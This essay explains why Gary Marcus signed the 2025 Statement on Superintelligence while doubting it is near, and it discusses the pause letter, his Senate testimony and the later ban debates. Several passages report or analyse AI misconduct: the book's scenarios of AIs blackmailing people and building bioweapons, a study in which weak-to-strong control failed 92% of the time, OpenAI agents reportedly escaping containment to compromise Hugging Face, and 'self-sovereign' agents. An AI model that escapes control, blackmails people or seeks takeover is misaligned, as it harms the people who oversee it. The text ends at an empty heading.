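# Why Gary Marcus signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence while doubting that superintelligence is near

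## Marcus's skepticism and the pause letter he signed in 2023

In October 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed a public statement asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can go ahead safely, and "strong public buy-in" (text posted by plex, *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025). His signature was puzzling because he had spent years arguing that the AI industry was nowhere near building superintelligence, and banning something nobody knows how to build seems pointless at first.

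A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. LLMs are the core of ChatGPT and similar systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, though definitions vary. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI, and the organisers of the 2025 statement define it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what people intend and respect their values.

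Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. According to the Taipei Times, he wrote his first AI program in high school, to translate Latin into English. After years of research on child psychology, he founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought. He co-wrote *Rebooting AI*, wrote *Taming Silicon Valley*, and writes a widely read newsletter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised the 2025 statement. Its president in 2023 was the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Marcus had signed an earlier FLI open letter in March 2023 and explained his reasons at length.

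### Why Marcus doubts that bigger models lead to AGI

Marcus's case starts from what a neural network does in training. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, he told Hoffmann that such a network approximates a function. It adjusts itself until its outputs are close to the right answers for a large set of examples. Marcus grants that an LLM approximates the way people use language extremely well, but he says that approximating a function is not the same as learning it. Someone who has learned a rule can apply it to a case unlike any they have met, whereas a system that has only fitted its examples has little basis for handling such a case.

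The demonstration he gives dates from 1998. Marcus took the small neural networks popular at the time, with a single hidden layer, and trained them on one of the simplest functions, f(x) = x, whose output is the same as its input. He used only even numbers for training, written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones.

In binary, every even number ends in 0 (six is 110) and every odd number ends in 1 (seven is 111), so a network trained only on even numbers has never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person looking at the same examples would conclude that the task is to copy the number. The training didn't force the network to that conclusion, because "copy the number but always end in 0" fits the even numbers equally well.

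Marcus describes this as the difference between interpolation (filling in between known cases) and extrapolation (going beyond them). Researchers now call the underlying problem distribution shift, in which a model is given cases unlike those in its training data. He also borrows the distinction between intension and extension from philosophy. The intension of "even number" is its abstract meaning, and the extension is the list of all even numbers. According to Marcus, neural networks work only from the list.

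A network from 1998 is far smaller and simpler than an LLM, so the experiment alone shows little about systems with many layers and a large share of the internet in their training data. Marcus relies on later work to extend the argument to LLMs. He cited to Hoffmann a paper in which six Apple researchers found, as he summarised it, that models do well on or near their training data and break down far from it. He also pointed to river-crossing puzzles, in which a boat can't carry all the passengers at once. Chatbots gave solutions to these that had the right form but included absurd steps in the middle.

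Marcus's argument against scaling follows from this. Training larger models on more data widens the range in which they can interpolate, but they perform about as badly as before outside it. AGI has to handle the unfamiliar, more or less by definition, so scaling alone will not produce it, however good the models get. Marcus made a similar point in The New Yorker as early as 2012, writing that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the moon, and he still had the line on his slides in 2023. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" added that LLMs would run into diminishing returns. That forecast about pace does not follow from the even-number result, and progress since then has counted against it.

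Marcus instead wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programs reason over explicit rules and representations. He compares the two to the modes of thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a working hybrid. He thinks such hybrids might get researchers part of the way, but does not think they would be enough.

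The same argument gives Marcus a reason to fear systems that he thinks other people overrate. If a model cannot grasp abstract principles, it cannot reliably follow instructions such as not to lie or not to discriminate by race or sex. The weakness that he thinks keeps LLMs short of AGI is therefore also an alignment problem, and it has arrived well before AGI.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March and was public about a week later. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the labs would not act quickly, they wrote, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write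 shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signatories also asked legislators for measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They added that they were not asking for a pause in AI development generally.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments," the open letter Marcus signed in 2023, raised concerns ranging from immediate to remote. It asked whether to let machines fill information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away even the fulfilling jobs, and whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity. Marcus cared mostly about the propaganda, but the argument that followed was mostly about the nonhuman minds.

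By 5 May, FLI had counted 27,565 signatures. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had a heated public debate with Marcus in 2019, also signed.

Marcus signed the letter with reservations, which he published in his newsletter the day the letter came out. He said he had not helped draft it, and asked what exactly counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" and how anyone would know, when OpenAI had published nothing about the model's architecture or training set. He supported "the spirit of the letter", by which he meant caution until people better understood the risks and benefits.

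The question about GPT-4 was fair. Margaret Mitchell, a former head of ethical AI research at Google and a critic of the letter, made the same complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that the letter meant models "larger than GPT-4". This replaced a vague criterion with a measurable one, but it was little use to anyone outside OpenAI while GPT-4's size remained secret.

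Marcus best explained why he signed the pause letter in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a post he wrote while the letter was still under embargo. A colleague had asked him whether the letter would stir up unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Marcus answered that he still believed LLMs had little to do with AGI and were, if anything, an "off-ramp" on the road to it. But he rejected the assumption that a machine must be highly intelligent to be highly dangerous.

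Marcus called the near-term danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, meaning software that is unreliable but very widely used, with access to the outside world. He argued that the critical variable is power, which often comes down to access, and gave the example of one idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world. LLMs had posed little problem as laboratory curiosities, but by March 2023 criminals had noticed them, and a startup called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned that week about their use in fraud, disinformation and terrorism. Marcus sketched a path from terrorists with LLMs to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen, and said only that its probability was not zero.

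Marcus did not dismiss the longer-term worry either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had begun to speak publicly about losing control of self-improving machines. Marcus did not see such machines as an immediate possibility, but he agreed with Hinton that it was reasonable to worry about them years ahead. "The real issue is control", he wrote, and people had little control over the systems they already had. He described LLMs as a dress rehearsal for later technology that might be even harder to control. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant could care about it for this reason, though in 2023 Marcus was more concerned about what criminals might do with chatbots.

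In an interview with McCarty Carino (2023) on 5 April, *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says*, Marcus agreed without qualification that malicious humans concerned him more than malicious machines. His most immediate fear was a flood of fake news in the 2024 American election. He mentioned that biologists had voluntarily held back from cloning and changing the human germline while they worked out whether the research was safe. He wanted something similar for AI, to give governments and companies a little time to agree on rules that did not yet exist.

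### The charge of hype

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, shared Marcus's low opinion of LLMs but attacked the letter. She objected in particular that FLI had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper she wrote with Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, to support the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Gebru said the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say", the Mail & Guardian reported, and Bender called the letter a "hot mess".

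Bender also told McCarty Carino (2023), in *Do we have an AI hype problem?*, that talk of AI taking over the world is a distraction and "a sales technique". It implies that a company whose product might end the world must have built something extraordinary, and it draws attention away from what the systems do now, such as repeating racist remarks or producing plausible text whether or not it is true. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames harm on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and urges regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the four authors agreed with some of FLI's proposals but thought that fearmongering overshadowed them.

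Other critics focused on the letter's sponsor, FLI, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. Commenters on *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a forum thread about the letter, complained that FLI had not verified signatures at first. In April, one of them noted that Musk had incorporated his own AI company two weeks before the letter's date.

Marcus dismissed most of these criticisms in *The Open Letter Controversy*. He argued that people should judge the letter by what it proposed, which was a brief pause on one specific kind of project with known risks and no known solutions. He said that many signatories, himself included, worried at least as much about the short term as the long term. He added that few of the critics had proposed an alternative, and that doing nothing was the most foolish option. He accepted the criticism that the letter was "hypey", but denied that this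 weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing at unprecedented scale with almost no regulation.

Marcus and Bender had similar views of the harms. As McCarty Carino pointed out at the time, many of the risks Bender wanted people to focus on were the ones Marcus gave as his reasons for signing. They disagreed about the effect of the letter's exaggeration. Bender thought it was harmful in itself because it lent support to the industry's account of its own products. Marcus was willing to accept it to get a public demand to slow down. His defence is weakest where he asks critics to judge the letter by its contents, because it claims that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", which is hard to reconcile with what he had been writing about LLMs for years.

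### The Senate hearing and the extinction statement

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The transcript, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is the clearest record of the regulation he wanted. Asked for specifics, he proposed a safety review before any wide release, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. A developer would have to make a safety case showing why the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would examine it. He also wanted a nimble agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, and public funding for research on trustworthy AI. He thought overseeing AI needed a Cabinet-level organisation and, in time, an international one. He warned of regulatory capture, in which rules accomplish nothing except to burden small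 companies until only large ones can comply.

Marcus repeated his technical argument from the even-number experiment here, where more was at stake. After Senator Mazie Hirono asked Altman which requests counted as harmful, Marcus said she had found the central scientific problem. Developers collect examples of harm and have the system check whether a new case resembles them. He told her that nobody had yet worked out how to give a machine a grasp of harm in general.

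Within two months of Marcus signing the letter, Senator Josh Hawley asked him whether he endorsed its six-month moratorium. Marcus said that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He favoured a moratorium on deployment until companies had good safety cases, and he was concerned about products that reach something like 100 million people without external review. The letter called for a halt to training, but he was not sure that training GPT-4's successor needed to stop. The letter therefore did not accurately describe the policy he favoured. His position fits his argument about access, since a model that stays in the laboratory can do little of the damage he had in mind.

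Marcus gave only loose estimates of timing. He said AGI was "not that close" and mentioned fifty years, though more for the sake of argument than as a prediction. He said much greater self-improvement in AI systems could come in two years or in twenty. When Senator Cory Booker remarked that nobody could put this genie back in the bottle, Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", and gave self-improving machines as an example. Later in the hearing, he said that long-term risk was not "where we are right now", but that regulators would have to think about it as such machines came nearer.

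Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed this extinction statement. Marcus did not sign it. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, an interview by Jammot (2023) for the news agency AFP, he said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete". He worried more that companies were building systems they could not control very well, which posed many risks, "maybe not literally existential".

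In the fuller version of the interview, which the Taipei Times carried, he imagined someone using AI to manipulate markets, Americans blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating to nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said. He also asked why signatories who were building the technology were working on it at all if they really believed in an existential risk. The pause letter also warned of losing control of civilisation, and he had put up with that, but it listed regulations he wanted. The one-sentence statement contained only the claim about extinction, which he doubted.

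The pause never happened. Six months after the letter was published, when it had more than 30,000 signatures, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to stop.

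## October 2025: the statement and Marcus's reasons for signing it

By the autumn of 2025 Marcus was as confident as ever that LLMs would not lead to AGI, and he thought other people were coming to agree. On 18 October, four days before FLI released its new statement, *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) listed what had gone wrong for the industry since June.

He began with a paper by Apple researchers on "reasoning" models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering. Marcus said it confirmed that such models still fail under distribution shift, a weakness he had been writing about for nearly thirty years. Several other papers, including one from Arizona State University, soon extended the finding. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which in his words "came late and fell short". In September Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, thanked Marcus for his critiques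 of LLMs and agreed with them. In October Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla who had worked at OpenAI twice, said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were nowhere close and that AGI was a decade away. The same month Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly challenged some claims that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had made about mathematics. Marcus concluded that anyone who thought the current approach was close to AGI was "delusional".

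The evidence available by October 2025 varied in strength, and only the papers bear directly on Marcus's technical argument. A late and disappointing product is some evidence of the industry's pace, but little evidence of what the next product will do. Marcus called Sutton's agreement "seismic" because Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that supporters of scaling like to cite, in which he argues that general methods that exploit more computing power end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. But Sutton is best known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. He could agree with Marcus that LLMs were the wrong approach without agreeing on which approach was right or how long it would take.

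Karpathy's estimate that AGI was a decade away matters most for understanding why Marcus signed. Marcus presented it as deflating news, and it was, compared with what AI companies were then predicting. A reader who commented on the post took "a decade away" to mean that nobody knew what AGI was or how to make it. In the post, Marcus made the weaker claim that AGI was not imminent and that LLMs were not the way to it. This leaves open the possibility that someone will reach AGI by another route during the careers of today's AI policymakers. In 2023 he had mentioned fifty years to the Senate, though only for the sake of argument.

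thezvi's *AI #139* lists Marcus that month in a large group that proposed a definition of AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, led the group, which also included Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. By their definition, AGI must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The superintelligence in FLI's statement must outperform everyone at nearly everything, so anyone who thought AGI was some way off would normally expect superintelligence to be further off still, unless AGI could improve itself very quickly.

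### Why he rejected extinction

In September 2025 Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for the Times Literary Supplement. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus summed up his advice to his newsletter readers as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade and The New York Times had likened it to Scientology, but Marcus thought the truth was somewhere in between.

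The review is behind a paywall, but the blogger thezvi, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted its main passages and answered them. Marcus broke the book's argument into three premises:

1. Superintelligence will inevitably come and will be smarter than people.
2. Any AI smarter than every human will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans.
3. Nothing can stop it except not building it.

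He mostly accepted the first premise, but thought the second and third were much less firm than the authors made out.

Marcus answered the second by pointing out that existing AI systems had not shown malice. This was his weakest objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on malice. As thezvi replied, they expect an AI that is indifferent to people or values other goals more. A company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse can kill the frogs without wishing them harm. The absence of malice in today's systems is therefore little reassurance about a far more capable system whose goal leaves no room for people.

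Marcus had a better case against the third premise. He accepted that a superintelligence might win a conflict with humanity but denied that it was bound to. He quoted the Prussian field marshal Moltke's remark that no plan survives contact with the enemy, and argued that an AI's first attack might fail and people would then fight back. A year later, Marcus (2026) restated this part of the review for his own readers in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He argued that a machine takeover might cause casualties but would not annihilate humans, because they live all over the world, are genetically varied and are very resilient.

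He also said the argument contained a statistical error. In its scenarios, AIs decide to make biological weapons and successfully blackmail everyone who stands in the way, all without the authorities noticing. Marcus objected that a plan requiring a series of improbable steps is very unlikely to succeed. If a plan needs five independent steps and each has an even chance of working, it works about 3% of the time.

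thezvi answered that the book does not describe a single chain that breaks at its first weak link. The AI in it tries many things, keeps backups and expects some of its moves to fail. This makes a large difference to the arithmetic. An AI with ten independent routes to the same end, each with a 3% chance, would succeed by at least one of them about 26% of the time. (The numbers are only illustrative.) However, the calculation assumes that a failed attempt leaves the AI free to try again, and Marcus's point about fighting back is that it might not. So the dispute is really about whether people would notice an early failure and respond effectively. thezvi did not believe that anyone would switch off the data centres at the first sign of trouble.

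Marcus could be wrong in that argument and still be right that extinction is unlikely, since killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. Even if he is right in that argument, it doesn't give anyone a reason to build superintelligence. Commenting on the review, thezvi argued that a large chance of such a system defeating humanity would be enough reason not to build it, even if defeat wasn't certain.

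### The text of the statement

FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. On its official website, the statement consists of a one-paragraph preamble and one sentence. In that sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

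In the preamble, FLI grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity. But it says that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade", and that this has raised concerns about economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and "even potential human extinction". FLI says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Opposition becomes common knowledge when the people who share it also know that the others do, which makes it easier for them to act.

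FLI's definition of superintelligence is demanding. It excludes a program that beats every mathematician at mathematics but is mediocre at other things, and an AI that only equals the best people at everything. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* includes comments from Jeffrey Ladish, one of the signers, who said the definition meant systems that could outthink people in every strategic domain, including persuasion, hacking, politics and coding.

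FLI did not specify a time limit, an enforcer, or a way to measure consensus or buy-in. It also did not say at what point in a project "development" begins. The 2025 statement does not include the regulations and safety protocols in the 2023 letter.

The signatories were a more unusual mix than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), highlights Bengio and Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. Prince Harry also signed. The release is now dated 27 March 2026, five months after the launch. thezvi counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, and FLI reported almost 65,000 in its October newsletter.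 An undated reading of the statement's counter gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

FLI published a poll alongside the statement. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported that 64% of American adults opposed developing superintelligence until developers had proven it safe, while 5% supported the status quo. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that the pollsters surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October. Axios also described the 64% as wanting an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development, which is a much stronger demand. Someone could oppose superintelligence until it is safe and still want companies to release better chatbots. FLI also had an interest in the result, and few poll respondents have thought much about what superintelligence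 is. The poll is decent evidence that Americans did not want a race, but weaker evidence that they wanted any particular law.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* compared the new statement with two earlier public appeals. The center had meant its own extinction statement of May 2023 to establish agreement about the risk, while FLI's pause letter demanded a specific policy on a clear timetable. In the center's view, the new statement both showed a broad consensus and called for action. thezvi likewise placed it between the other two, as more prescriptive than naming a priority but short of a call to pause now.

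This middle position attracted people who had disagreed about the earlier appeals. The blogger thezvi had thought the pause letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but had gladly signed the extinction statement. Marcus had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. Both signed the 2025 statement. Soares also supported it, although he would have worded it differently. Only weeks earlier, Marcus had written in the Times Literary Supplement that the central argument of Soares's book did not hold up.

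### What he had said in favour of caution

In 2023 Marcus published his reservations about the pause letter on the day it came out. The reasons below for signing the 2025 statement come from his other dated writings, not from an explanation of his signature. They show what he believed around the time he signed, but we can only guess which of these beliefs persuaded him.

The best evidence is the same book review in which he rejected extinction. Before criticising the argument, Marcus listed what he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had got right, and thezvi reproduced the list. Marcus first said that nobody should ignore rogue AI, because nobody knows for sure what future systems will do. He then wrote that alignment currently had no solution, and that finding one was extremely important and would be extremely hard.

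Marcus next wrote that "Superintelligence might come relatively soon, and it could be dangerous", about a month before he told his newsletter readers that AGI was not imminent. The two remarks are compatible, since something can be unlikely in the next few years and still possible within a decade or two. In 2025 he was confident that LLMs alone would not produce superintelligence, but he was much less confident about when something else might, so it is misleading to say he thought it was safely remote.

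He also wrote that superintelligence could matter more than any other trend, that governments should be more concerned, and that AI's short-term economic benefits might not be worth the long-term risks. Together these points come close to the case for the statement. If nobody can align a superintelligence and the benefits may not justify the danger, it makes sense to require scientific agreement on safety before anyone builds one. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, which was the whole subject of the extinction statement that Marcus did not sign. In 2025, FLI mentioned extinction only in the preamble, as the last of several worries.

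Marcus was also unhappy with existing AI systems. On 3 September, Marcus (2025) pointed readers to his new essay in The New York Times with a headline that scaling had not produced AGI or superintelligence, "let alone AI we could trust". He had made the same complaint to the Senate in 2023. If companies could not make a chatbot trustworthy, he had little reason to think they could make a far more powerful system trustworthy.

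Marcus's later writing gives some evidence of the kind of restriction he prefers. In September 2026, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban and praised a proposal to let companies build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. He liked the incentive this would give companies to meet a high standard. The 2025 statement also allows its ban to end, but leaves that judgement to scientists and the public. Marcus wrote this nearly a year after signing, so it cannot establish what he was thinking in October 2025.

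### The two signatures compared

| | 2023 pause letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed period |
| What would lift the restriction | The end of the pause, during which labs and outside experts were to write safety protocols | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
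| Who must act | AI labs, or governments if the labs refused | Not specified |
| Did the target exist? | GPT-4 did, and more powerful models were the obvious next step | No |
| Marcus's reasons | Caution, misuse, and poor control over unreliable systems with wide access | From his September 2025 review: unsolved alignment, possible danger from superintelligence, too little concern among governments |
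| Marcus's reservations | Unclear threshold; he told the Senate he preferred a moratorium on deployment | None known about the statement itself; in the review he rejected the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone |

If the labs had obeyed the 2023 letter, it would have immediately stopped work on the next generation of models. Marcus doubted that those models would be AGI, but they were products that companies wanted to train and sell. By his own forecast, the 2025 statement would stop nothing for years. thezvi made the same observation about the statement's loudest critics. Many of them also did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. The ban would affect current work if "development" covered present-day research by companies that say superintelligence is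 their goal.

The statement would also have done nothing about most of the harms that led him to sign in 2023. A chatbot that helps a fraudster or floods an election with fake news is far from superintelligence, and under the 2025 statement a company could release it to a hundred million people without outside review.

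## Can someone who thinks superintelligence is distant support banning it?

Someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away can still support banning it, based on any of three arguments. Marcus has stated premises of two of them, but other people put the arguments together, so they shouldn't be read as his own account of why he signed.

### Three arguments for banning something distant

A ban on something nobody can build takes nothing away from anyone yet, and it gives some protection if superintelligence arrives sooner than expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, made the first of these points when he answered critics who themselves doubted that superintelligence was near. AI forecasts have been wrong before. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate about the statement, Tegmark recalled that six years earlier most professors he knew had thought AI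 with a human-level command of language was probably decades away. Marcus left room for this kind of error when he wrote in September 2025 that superintelligence might come relatively soon, but he did not argue that a ban would be a precaution with little downside.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues against waiting to ban superintelligence until it looks closer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Soares does, presented it in 2026 as a treaty that would put a prohibition like FLI's into practice. They argue that researchers can't reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that AI chips will spread and become harder to track while governments wait. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to control its use, which is more intrusive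 than controlling training. These are good reasons for a skeptic who is unsure of the date to support a ban now, though someone certain that superintelligence was forty years away could safely wait ten years.

Another argument for a ban doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive. Tegmark told Ball that he was concerned "regardless of whether it happens in three years or ten", because people were closer to knowing how to build superintelligence than how to control it. On this view, the world needs a ban if people will learn to build superintelligence before they learn to control it. For example, if building it takes forty years and controlling it takes sixty, a ban is needed for the twenty years in between, but no ban is needed if building it takes five years and controlling it takes three.

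Tegmark could point to his own work with three MIT students to support his pessimism. They modelled a popular proposal in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Because they modelled only one method, the result is better evidence against that method than against control in general.

Marcus comes closest to this control-first argument. He wrote in 2023 that the real issue was control, and in 2025 that alignment had no solution. But his skepticism complicates the argument, because if superintelligence depends on ideas nobody has had yet, researchers don't know what they will have to control and may struggle to solve the control problem in advance. A rule against building superintelligence until it can be controlled could then last a very long time.

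The remaining argument is that the race to superintelligence does damage even if nobody wins it. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence and that scaling LLMs will not produce it, which is close to Marcus's view. Newport also thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race become careless about the harm they cause along the way.

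His example was an incident from that summer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Newport, OpenAI had removed restrictions from a common technology and set many agents loose with poor containment, because it wanted progress on a hacking test that it saw as a step towards superintelligence. He compared this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one finishes the course.

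Newport is less convincing about motive. He relied on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he conceded that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing may have been a factor. Commercial rivalry can also make a company careless, and a ban on superintelligence would not end that rivalry. In the essay, Newport called for "intervention" against the LLM companies but did not specify a ban, and he wanted AI research in general to continue.

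### What a skeptic can afford

How much these arguments justify depends on what the ban costs. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let p be the chance that superintelligence becomes buildable in some period, such as the next twenty years. Let N be the net harm that a ban would prevent in that case, after subtracting the benefits people would give up and allowing for the chance that the ban fails. Let c be the cost of the ban if superintelligence does not become buildable, including lost research, delayed products and enforcement. The ban is worth having when

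pN > (1 − p)c

Suppose N is 100. If p is 2%, the left side is 2, so c has to stay below 2 ÷ 0.98, or about 2.04. If p is 20%, c has to stay below 25. A ban with a c of 1 is worthwhile on either forecast, while a ban with a c of 10 is worthwhile only at 20%. So the skeptic can support a ban, but only a narrow one.

If Newport is right that stopping the race would prevent harm even if superintelligence never arrives, that benefit lowers c and could in principle make it negative. The ban would then be worth having whatever p is. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near superintelligence as FLI defines it. To prevent incidents like that one, a ban would have to cover ordinary LLM research, which would increase its other harms.

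A very low p has also become harder to defend. One of Newport's readers replied that in early 2026 the best models could not score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test that does not use language, and that by September they had solved it. Progress that fast is a reason not to be confident in an estimate of twenty years, although solving one test is far from outperforming everyone at nearly everything.

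### The objections from Krishnan and Ball

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, had nearly the same forecast as Marcus but opposed the statement. He had said he did not expect AGI soon, let alone superintelligence, yet he called FLI's text a "Stop AI" letter. thezvi objected that Krishnan was equating two very different things.

Krishnan's position makes more sense if he expected the eventual law to be much broader than the statement. That was a plausible expectation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in 2026, defined superintelligence to include systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks.

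Krishnan was endorsing Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and who called the statement counterproductive and silly. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. What bothered him was the condition, which he summarised as "until proven safe", because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. (The statement asks for scientific consensus, which is not the same as proof.)

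In the debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it. He expected that by about 2030 somebody would have an AI that had largely solved mathematics and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. He worried that the legal definition would cover such an AI. He also argued that researchers can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting. If the law let only one approved group do that, the result would be a monopoly, or perhaps a global government cartel. Ball feared tyranny most, more than losing a technological race to China.

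Most people who answered Ball defended the statement without treating it as a draft law. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that vague statements of values let people discover how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can come later. He also asked why even Ball's version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball, and was surprised that Ball would have preferred a flat "never".

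Tegmark pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He was right, and this limits the analogy. The child labour example shows that people can reasonably demand a ban before anyone has drafted it, but not that anyone can draft a good ban on superintelligence.

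thezvi complained that Ball and Krishnan offered only two choices, building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible or accepting a global body with unchecked power. He did not believe those were the only ones. But he agreed that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and wanted developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead.

In the debate Tegmark also proposed avoiding the problem of defining superintelligence by leaving it out of the law. Regulators would name the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and a developer would have to persuade independent experts that its system was safe enough. Drug regulators similarly make companies measure a medicine's side effects before selling it, rather than keeping a list of forbidden birth defects.

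Ball noticed at once that this turns the ban into a licensing system. It could apply to models long before superintelligence, and Ball feared regulators would end up blocking useful models for threatening jobs. For a skeptic, Tegmark's version has greater near-term drawbacks than a ban on superintelligence alone. But it is also close to the safety review Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023, and it would do something about the nearer harms he cared about then.

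Ball and Tegmark differed most over how much harm a ban would prevent. Shapira asked each for his p(doom), the probability he gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Ball said about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI stays without safety rules. Yet Ball told Wiblin, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that some form of superintelligence was very likely within twenty years. In the terms of the illustration, Ball has a high p, a low N and a high c, and he opposed the statement. A person's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive is therefore a poor guide to whether they will support a ban.

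Ball has since become more open to slowing down. By September 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and Axios reported on an essay in which he described "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power outside human control. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists him among the signers of a letter about being able to pace frontier AI, a much weaker position than endorsing a ban.

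### How narrow a ban could be

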